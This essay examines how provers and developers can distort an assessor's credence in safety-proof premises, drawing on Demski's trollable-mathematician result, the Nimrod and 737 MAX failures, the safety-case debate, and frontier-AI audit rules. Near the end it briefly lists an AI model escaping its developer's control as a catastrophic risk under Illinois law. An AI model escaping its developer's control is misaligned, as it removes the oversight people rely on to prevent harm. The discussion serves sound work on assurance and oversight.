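An interested prover can publish a series of theorems, choosing each one in light of how the assessor reacted to the last. This could matter when a premise is a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted, such as the assumption that some problem in cryptography is hard. A company that can't prove the statement would still want its customers to believe it, and a competitor would want them to doubt it.

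*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) shows that a prover can mislead a certain kind of reasoner using only true theorems. A computer program can calculate this reasoner's credence in every statement of arithmetic, and the reasoner updates by Bayes's rule whenever the prover shows it a proof. As long as a statement remains undecided, the prover can push the reasoner's credence in it as close to 0 or 1 as it likes.

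### Halving the odds

In this section, φ is an undecided mathematical statement, not a safety property. Suppose the reasoner's credence in φ is ½. The prover has calculated a distant digit of π and found that it is even. The reasoner doesn't know the digit and gives a probability of ½ that it is even, whether or not φ is true. The prover now proves "if φ, then this digit is even", which is a true theorem because the digit is even regardless of φ.

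| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| φ is true and the digit is even | 25% | 33% |
| φ is true and the digit is odd | 25% | 0 |
| φ is false | 50% | 67% |

The theorem rules out only the second row. The reasoner's credence in φ therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the digit is unrelated to φ.

The general proof, which Demski credits mainly to his colleague Scott Garrabrant, works the same way. Let ψ be a theorem to which the reasoner gives at most even odds if φ is true, so that P(ψ | φ) ≤ ½. After the prover shows that φ implies ψ, all that remains of φ's probability is

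P(φ and ψ) ≤ ½ P(φ),

while the probability of "not φ" loses nothing. The odds on φ therefore fall by at least half. The prover then finds another ψ and repeats the trick. If the reasoner starts at ½ and gives each new ψ exactly even odds, its credence in φ after n theorems is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. After seven theorems it is 1/129, or less than 1%.

More surprising theorems change the reasoner's credence in φ faster. Suppose the reasoner gives a 10% chance that a digit is 7, and the prover knows that it is. By proving "if φ, then this digit is 7", the prover cuts the reasoner's odds on φ to a tenth of what they were. Two theorems like that take the credence from 50% to just under 1%. To raise the credence instead, the prover proves "if not φ, then this digit is 7".

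The result depends on several conditions:

- A program can calculate the reasoner's credences.
- The credences obey the rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not", though the reasoner may miss deeper logical connections.
- The reasoner never gives a theorem a credence of zero.
- The reasoner's credence in φ is not already 0 or 1.
- The reasoner has not yet recognized ψ as a theorem. If it already knew that the digit was even, "if φ, then this digit is even" would tell it nothing.

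Under these conditions, a suitable ψ always exists. If none existed, the reasoner would, assuming φ, give every theorem more than even odds. It would give every refutable statement less than even odds, because the negation of a refutable statement is a theorem. A program could therefore tell provable statements from refutable ones by calculating the reasoner's credences.

No program can answer every statement of arithmetic, saying "yes" to every provable one and "no" to every refutable one. If such a program existed, a logician could use the method behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem to write a statement G of arithmetic that is true exactly when the program answers "no" to G. If the program answered "no", its calculation would be a proof of G, so it should have answered "yes". If it answered "yes", its calculation would refute G, so it should have answered "no".

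### A prover who needs no cunning

Demski soon sketched an argument that the prover doesn't have to search for the right ψ and can instead go through all the theorems of arithmetic in turn, showing that φ implies each one. φ's probability then shrinks toward the probability that φ and all those theorems are true together. That probability is zero for a reasoner whose credences a program can calculate. Even a reasoner that has more computing power than the prover, or correctly guesses which theorem comes next, isn't protected unless it proves the theorems first.

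Demski and Garrabrant explain the underlying problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019). No program can compute credences that are fully consistent with a theory as rich as arithmetic, so the reasoner starts with no correct hypothesis. This is like using Bengio and colleagues' shortlist of theories when the true theory has a prior of zero. As the reasoner learns more true mathematics, its credences can swing back and forth instead of approaching sensible values.

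A series of true theorems can mislead even without a malicious prover. Demski was more worried that reasoners might mislead themselves by looking for proofs in an unlucky order. People who distrust an assumption, for example, may spend their time looking for strange things that follow from it. Demski mentions the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one cuts a solid ball into a few pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. Learning of the paradox may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom, but anyone who looked only for such paradoxes would end up doubting it too much.

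### A floor under every credence

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes a way to protect the reasoner, found by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. The reasoner treats theorems as if they were drawn at random. Every statement has a fixed chance of being drawn each time, except that the process skips any statement that contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's credence in φ is the probability that φ will be drawn at some point. When the prover shows its tenth theorem, the reasoner updates on the fact that this statement was drawn tenth, not merely on its being true.

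Suppose φ and its negation each have a 5% chance of coming up in every draw. No matter how many theorems the prover has shown, φ has at least a 5% chance of coming up next unless those theorems contradict it, and the same is true of its negation. The reasoner's credence in φ therefore stays between 5% and 95% until the theorems prove or disprove φ.

The implications still have some effect. In a small example, the only statements left to draw are φ, seven ψs and the negations of all eight, each equally likely. Showing that φ implies each of the seven ψs lowers the credence in φ from 50% to about 12%, whereas the original reasoner's credence would have dropped below 1%.

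Eisenstat's reasoner also approaches a fixed credence in each statement. That credence depends on which theorems the prover eventually shows but not on their order, so the prover can't gain anything in the long run by rearranging them.

However, most statements get little protection. The chances in the lottery can't add up to more than 100%, so at most 20 statements can have a floor of 5% or more. Nearly all the others have a floor too low to limit the prover much.

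More seriously, the reasoner learns few general patterns. If a computer program printed a thousand statements and all of them turned out to be true, most people would start to trust the next one. Eisenstat's reasoner doesn't, because it expects every draw to come from the same lottery whatever it has seen so far. It also doesn't notice that a prover who has shown fifty theorems unfavorable to φ will probably show another.

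*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) tries to fix this by giving the reasoner a pool of randomly chosen programs, each of which accepts or rejects lists of statements. A program is removed if it takes too long or rejects something the prover has already shown, so the remaining programs represent patterns that have held so far. But some patterns can eventually rule out both a statement and its negation. The reasoner then comes to expect such a pattern to fail eventually, even if it never does. The post leaves open both this problem and how the reasoner should predict when theorems will arrive. Another method, logical induction, avoids the manipulation by giving up strict Bayesian updating.

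### Asking why the prover showed this theorem

A person shown a proof that "if φ, then this digit of π is even" would probably ask why anyone had bothered to prove it. Suppose the reasoner knew that the prover calculated the digit first and would have written "odd" if it had been odd. The prover was then equally likely to show this theorem whether φ is true or false, so the reasoner's credence in φ should stay at ½. Demski reports that somebody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this point about his 2016 result, but he had not yet found a good way to build it into the reasoner.

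In a 2020 essay, he argued that there is a limit to how well any reasoner can do this. He gave a sketch of a proof, not a complete one. A listener hears a series of statements from a speaker, who may choose what to reveal. According to the sketch, no Bayesian listener can have all of the following:

- A rich set of hypotheses about the speaker. For any list of statements that a program could produce, the listener gives some credence to the speaker working through that list.
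- Belief in the speaker's honesty. The listener is certain of a statement, given that the speaker asserts it.
- Minimal consistency. The listener's credences in a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- Computable beliefs, meaning that a program can calculate the listener's credences.

Suppose the speaker lists the theorems of arithmetic. A listener with rich hypotheses gives this possibility some credence from the start, and after enough statements that credence can rise above 50%. The listener is then more than 50% sure that the speaker will eventually assert each theorem and, because it trusts the speaker, must also be more than 50% sure that each theorem is true. By minimal consistency, it is less than 50% sure of every refutable statement. Its credences would again separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, so no program could calculate them.

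When a listener trusts a speaker, a hypothesis about what the speaker will say commits the listener to beliefs about the world that it cannot work out. This happens even though the speaker in this argument isn't especially clever or hard to predict, since a simple program can list the theorems of arithmetic if it has unlimited time.

One reader objected that the listener might be mistaken about which statements are theorems, and so doubt that the speaker would ever assert a particular one. Demski answered that a Bayesian can't make this mistake. If a listener is more than 50% sure of a hypothesis that implies the speaker will assert a statement, it must also be more than 50% sure that the speaker will assert it.

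The reader then suggested that the real problem was the assumption that the listener can already work out everything a hypothesis predicts about the distant future, rather than honesty or selective evidence. Demski agreed that the essay might be better framed as a limit on how much Eisenstat's reasoner could learn, but replied that the Bayesian notion of belief doesn't allow a hypothesis to have consequences the listener can't yet see. This seems right, and it makes the result less alarming for human assessors, who are used to not seeing all the consequences of what they believe.

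Weakening the assumption of honesty doesn't help much. Suppose the listener is only 90% sure of each statement, given that the speaker asserts it. Once the listener is 56% sure that the speaker is listing the theorems, it must be more than 50% sure of every theorem (0.9 × 0.56 = 0.504), and the same contradiction follows.

Demski's essay had no practical example of the failure. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) proposes one, in which two camps of news sources each want to persuade a reader who doesn't know how reliable any of them is. Whichever camp persuades the reader, its sources will seem mostly believable and the other camp's mostly not. Newspaper readers do face this difficulty, but it is less serious in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm each theorem whichever camp it came from.

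In practice, an assessor can replace the rich set of hypotheses with a few, such as that the company shows everything it finds or that it shows only what helps sales. The earlier calculation about a missing theorem made the same simplification, using a single number for the chance that the company would have proved more if it could.

### Theorems that could have gone the other way

Conditional theorems can still be good evidence about an undecided statement. P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions they can check quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014) that the probability that they do is closer to 99% than to 50%.

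Much of Aaronson's evidence consists of theorems about what would make P and NP equal. One concerns the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they cover all n items. A fast method that Václav Chvátal analyzed in 1979 never uses more than about ln(n) times the minimum number of sets. Researchers later proved that a fast method with a guarantee even slightly better than ln(n) would make P equal to NP. If they had proved the same for ln(n) itself, Chvátal's method would have shown that P equals NP. The two results have unrelated proofs, yet both stop at ln(n). Aaronson describes many near misses of this kind, which are easy to explain if P and NP differ and would otherwise be strange coincidences.

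Each of those theorems was a test that P ≠ NP could have failed. The theorem about the digit of π was not a test of φ, because the prover could have written a similar theorem whatever the digit was. Researchers have also had tens of thousands of problems on which to try to show that P equals NP, and anyone who succeeded would have become famous. By contrast, a company that publishes fifty theorems supporting its own hardness assumption may have searched only for favorable results.

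An assessor who receives such a series can delete the words "if φ" from each theorem and check whether the proof still works. If it does, as it would for the digit of π, the theorem was never evidence about φ. A prover could disguise this by using φ unnecessarily in the proof, so the assessor can also check whether "not φ" has the same consequence. If both φ and "not φ" imply that the digit is even, the two theorems together prove only that it is even, and the reasoner's credence in φ returns to ½.

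The assessor can also use Eisenstat's floor, deciding in advance that no number of conditional theorems will move their credence in an unproved assumption outside, say, 5% to 95%. This limits how far a selective prover can mislead them, but it would also stop them from ever being as confident as Aaronson that P ≠ NP. A tight limit makes more sense when one interested party supplied all the theorems than when many independent researchers did.

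A series of theorems can distort only the assessor's credences in a safety proof's premises, so none of this weakens a single valid proof. The assessor can easily guard against the distortion for most premises about the physical world by checking them directly. In principle, the robot company could raise the idealized reasoner's credence in its 0.5 m/s premise by proving that "if anyone here walks faster than 0.5 m/s, this digit of π is even", but an assessor could ignore the theorem and use a stopwatch to time the next person who walks down the aisle.

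## Who should choose the premises

So far, the robot company has chosen its own premises and the assessor has had to find the bad ones afterward. A regulator or a large customer may be able to set some of them before anyone writes a proof, such as the walking speed to assume for people. But whoever sets them may have their own interests, or know less about the robot than the company does. Both problems appear in two well-documented aircraft assessments. Neither was a formal proof, but each rested on a false premise that several organizations accepted.

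### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refueling and touched a hot pipe. Britain's Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

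The inquiry's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed because, like the robot's year in empty aisles, it came partly from easier conditions. Engineers had added the permanent air-to-air refueling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s.

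The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately didn't tell the MOD how many remained. An MOD team then labeled the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. An assessor who knew only that an independent adviser had signed off would have been badly misled.

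In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeats the review's main remedies. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and have the regulator or the armed services write them instead of industry, with a major role for front-line crews and maintenance staff. Nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped with the original safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

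This gives the choice of premises to people who know how the aircraft really flies and who might die if a premise is false. It doesn't remove every conflict of interest. While BAE Systems was working on the safety case, the part of the MOD that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that such pressures had distracted the ministry from safety.

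### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traces part of the problem to a premise about pilots.

The MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. Pilots could reverse this with a switch, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading.

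Boeing had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS activated by mistake: minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were. Boeing chose "major", assuming pilots would recognize the problem and correct it immediately.

Boeing checked this in a flight simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure that could trigger the movement. In the accidents, the sensor failure also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had much more to make sense of than the pilots in the simulator. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of so many simultaneous alerts in its assumptions.

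The premise came from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than from Boeing. The FAA's guidance said that pilots could be assumed to take immediate action, and Boeing used the same assumption for all its models. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, as saying that both Boeing and the FAA had expected crews to react differently. The FAA also had reason to doubt its guidance, because a study it conducted with the industry had reported in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

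Boeing still chose the situation in which to test the premise. The NTSB doesn't accuse Boeing of picking an easy test to get a lower rating. But an assessor could have seen that the premise matched official guidance and that Boeing had tested it with real pilots, and still missed that the test left out most of what a crew would see and hear.

### Four ways to limit the prover's choice

An outside body can set the specification and the threat model before anyone attempts a proof. For the robot, a safety agency might require the proof to assume that people approach at up to 1.5 m/s, that any contact counts as a collision, and that an attacker may put tape on the camera. The company could then no longer assume that people approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, or decide that slow impacts don't count as collisions.

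The company could still adjust any assumption the agency had left open. To keep the robot moving at 2 m/s, it could assume a camera range of 3.2 m or braking of 3.85 m/s². The agency would have to set or measure these values as well, but the company knows far more about its camera and brakes than the agency does.

Fixed requirements also tend to be based on earlier systems. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) warns that such guidelines may not cover the hazards of new systems. He discusses the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical programs. He reports that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, but that investigators had traced some to faulty requirements for the software. The MAX fits this description, since MCAS reacted to a false reading as designed.

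The agency may be biased too. If the public blames it for accidents but not for slow deliveries, it may assume that people sprint at 8 m/s, and then the robot can hardly move. If it relies on the industry for expertise, it may choose assumptions that are too lenient.

Another approach is to make the company prove safety under a list of alternative assumptions that someone else wrote. Suppose the agency's list contains these four situations, in each of which a person walks toward the robot at 1.5 m/s:

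| Situation | Fastest robot with a proof | Time to cross a 30 m aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, clear view | 1.3 m/s | 23 s |
| Dusty floor, where the robot brakes at 1 m/s² | 0.8 m/s | 38 s |
| Clean floor, but a shelf hides the person until they are 1 m away | 0.63 m/s | 48 s |
| Dusty floor and a shelf | 0.37 m/s | 81 s |

To satisfy the whole list, the robot has to travel at the slowest of these speeds. It takes 81 seconds to cross an aisle that the original robot crossed in 15. The agency could instead let the company prove what it can and publish the situations where the proof fails, so a warehouse with clean floors could run the robot faster.

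The company now has to cover every situation on the list, but it has no reason to protect people in situations the list leaves out. If the agency had listed dust and shelves only separately, a robot traveling at 0.63 m/s would have met the requirements. That robot would still hit someone who walked out from behind a shelf on a dusty floor. The people who write the list therefore need to know which problems occur together, and warehouse workers may know this better than the agency or the company.

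An assessor can also pay a rival to attack the premises. The rival has a reason to raise cases the company would prefer to ignore, such as forklifts. A rival who must produce a measurement or a working attack can show that a premise is false, which experts who only argue over the same survey cannot do.

A rival's reward for finding a false premise must be large enough to make the search worthwhile. Suppose a search costs $10,000, there is a 5% chance that a premise is false, and the rival would find a false premise half the time. The rival then has a 2.5% chance of earning the reward, so the reward must exceed $400,000 for the rival to expect a profit. The reward has to be larger when the premises are more plausible, which makes this method expensive for the systems that need the most assurance. A flat fee is cheaper, but a rival who gets paid either way may not look hard for false premises,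 just as QinetiQ failed to.

How much a failed attack on the premises should reassure the assessor depends on the attacker's skill. If this rival finds nothing, the assessor's doubt about the premises should drop from 5% to about 2.6%. If the company picked a rival who finds only one false premise in ten, the doubt should drop only to 4.5%. The company should therefore have no say in who the rival is. A rival who sells a competing robot will look hard but may exaggerate, so the assessor should pay for results that other people can reproduce rather than opinions. The company may also reasonably object to showing a competitor its designs.

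Finally, permission to use the system can lapse when monitoring shows that a premise has failed. This suits premises that can change, such as how dusty a floor is. False alarms interrupt useful work, however, and the company may still choose what to monitor and how to report it. An agency without its own sensors would depend on the company's data.

The 737 MAX had a warning of this kind before anybody died. On the flight before the first crash, a different crew faced the same sensor fault in the same aircraft. They countered several automatic movements before the captain switched off the motor that made them, and they landed safely. The NTSB counts this among the three flights on which pilots didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. Under a strict rule, permission would have lapsed that day if somebody had recognized what had happened. But the captain reported only some of the warnings to an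 engineer, and the aircraft crashed on its next flight. The FAA then ordered Boeing to describe the symptoms in more detail in its manual and include instructions for responding, but a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

These methods work best for different premises, so an assessor can combine them. Outsiders can easily measure how fast people walk, so an agency should set that number. A list of alternatives is useful when nobody knows which of several assumptions will hold. A rival is most likely to notice what everyone else left out. If the company has to keep one choice, it should be something the assessor can check directly, such as the robot's own speed limit.

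### The dispute over safety cases

Engineers have argued for years about whether asking developers for a safety case encourages them to choose convenient premises. The best-known critic of safety cases is probably Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), her criticisms are that developers look for evidence for a conclusion they have already reached, that they often write the case after finishing the design, and that the work becomes a paperwork exercise. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. It cites the Nimrod as an example.

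The first criticism, confirmation bias, matters most for a safety proof because it explains how an honest company can end up with favorable premises. Engineers who believe their robot is safe will question a measured walking speed of 1.5 m/s, because the proof fails at that speed, but accept 0.5 m/s without checking it.

According to a participant in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, Leveson also worries that a safety case can lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should be acting as adversaries. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why, if this was such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft didn't suffer from it too. The FAA later approved Boeing's assessment of the MAX, which weakens his objection. But that assessment used the established aviation process, so the MAX gives little reason to prefer that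 process to safety cases.

This supports another participant's point in the same *NYTimes* thread that confirmation bias is a natural human failing and affects every kind of regulation. That participant, an engineer, had found a safety case a clear way to communicate with a rail authority during a three-year project. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson likewise accepts that one of Leveson's papers contains useful reminders of the limits of safety cases, but denies that it shows they don't work. He adds that published data, for example from the North Sea, don't support one of the paper's bolder statements.

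Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, give the most candid defense. They deny that developers always write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. They also concede that there is little good evidence that safety cases improve safety. The same is true of most safety work, because its effects are hard to measure. They would therefore rather ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

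Hawkins's remedy is to make challenging the argument part of the process. Each time the developers break a claim into smaller ones, they have to look for reasons the argument might fail and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers examine the result. They start with a claim such as "the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", which they investigate rather than defend.

This should help, especially because it happens early enough to change the design. But the developers still think of most of the challenges themselves, and engineers who forgot about shelves when they wrote the proof may forget them again when they look for objections. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports in its abstract that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult and may be impossible. A second team required to argue that the robot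 is unsafe would at least be biased in the other direction.

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" despite what he found. The Nimrod's safety case failed because people didn't do the work, and a different format would not have made QinetiQ read the reports. Still, Leveson has a point that asking someone to argue for safety is a poor way to find danger. An assessor can act on it with little extra work by asking the robot company for both its proof and the most plausible way its robot could hurt someone.

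### Who sets the assumptions for frontier AI?

In their proposal for guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to demonstrate safety but let society decide what counts as safe enough. They mention a societal risk curve, which shows how many harmful events of each size society will tolerate per year. A developer could then no longer choose an easy target and call the result safe.

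The public is well placed to choose the safety specification, since it concerns the risks people are willing to bear. But even a perfectly democratic specification does not determine the world model. People could agree that a warehouse robot may injure at most one person in ten thousand years of operation, and the company could still prove that the robot meets this target by assuming that everyone walks slowly.

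In a May 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann takes the deliberation a little further, seeking ways for diverse groups to discuss acceptable risks and specifications, along with mathematical methods for combining their preferences. The choice of method can matter a great deal. Suppose three groups would accept yearly risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The median is 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 2,700, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 1 in 22,000. Each is defensible, but they differ by up to a factor of eight, so whoever chooses the method should do so before learning what the groups want.

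Ammann also wants tools that help people state their assumptions, including knowledge they have never put into words or that is spread among several groups. Such tools could let front-line workers contribute what they know to world models, as Haddon-Cave wanted crews to do for the Nimrod. For example, a forklift driver can tell an engineer which corners are dangerous without understanding probability distributions. These are research goals, however, and the thesis doesn't include a formal right for the public to reject a developer's world model.

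Illinois has gone further in practice, though with a narrower check. On July 6, 2026, the governor signed SB 315, the first US law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The audits are annual, begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

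The state defines the catastrophic risks that developers must address. They cover mass casualties or property damage to which an AI model contributes by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control. The developer then writes the framework for managing those risks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that the developer also hires the auditor.

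In such an audit, the auditor could confirm that the robot company had tested its brakes as often as it promised, but never check the 0.5 m/s premise. British railways had this problem long before AI. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who complained that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate in the first place.

A compliance audit is still worth having, because a framework is no use if the developer ignores it, and outsiders can't easily find that out. The law also makes developers publish their frameworks, which lets critics challenge the assumptions. It protects employees who raise concerns, and they may know which assumptions are false. The penalties are small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to need an audit.

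Developers also have some influence over the rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical apart from the audits, and that OpenAI has endorsed their shared framework as the basis for a national standard. A company may support a good rule because complying with one standard is cheaper than complying with fifty, but its support is not evidence that the rule is strict.

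An outside review of a developer's own risk report can go deeper than a compliance audit, because the reviewer may dispute the threat model itself. But the developer drafts the initial list of threats and usually controls which internal records and models the reviewer sees. A reviewer who can add threats, run new tests and publish disagreements without the developer's permission has a real say in the assumptions. One who can only comment on the report may not know what it omits, like someone assessing the company's survey without knowing that the observers stood in the packing area.

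The federal government has so far let the companies choose their own auditors. Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could require each company to document its assumptions without settling whether any of them is true. Until the standards appear, auditors may have only the companies' own assumptions to work with.
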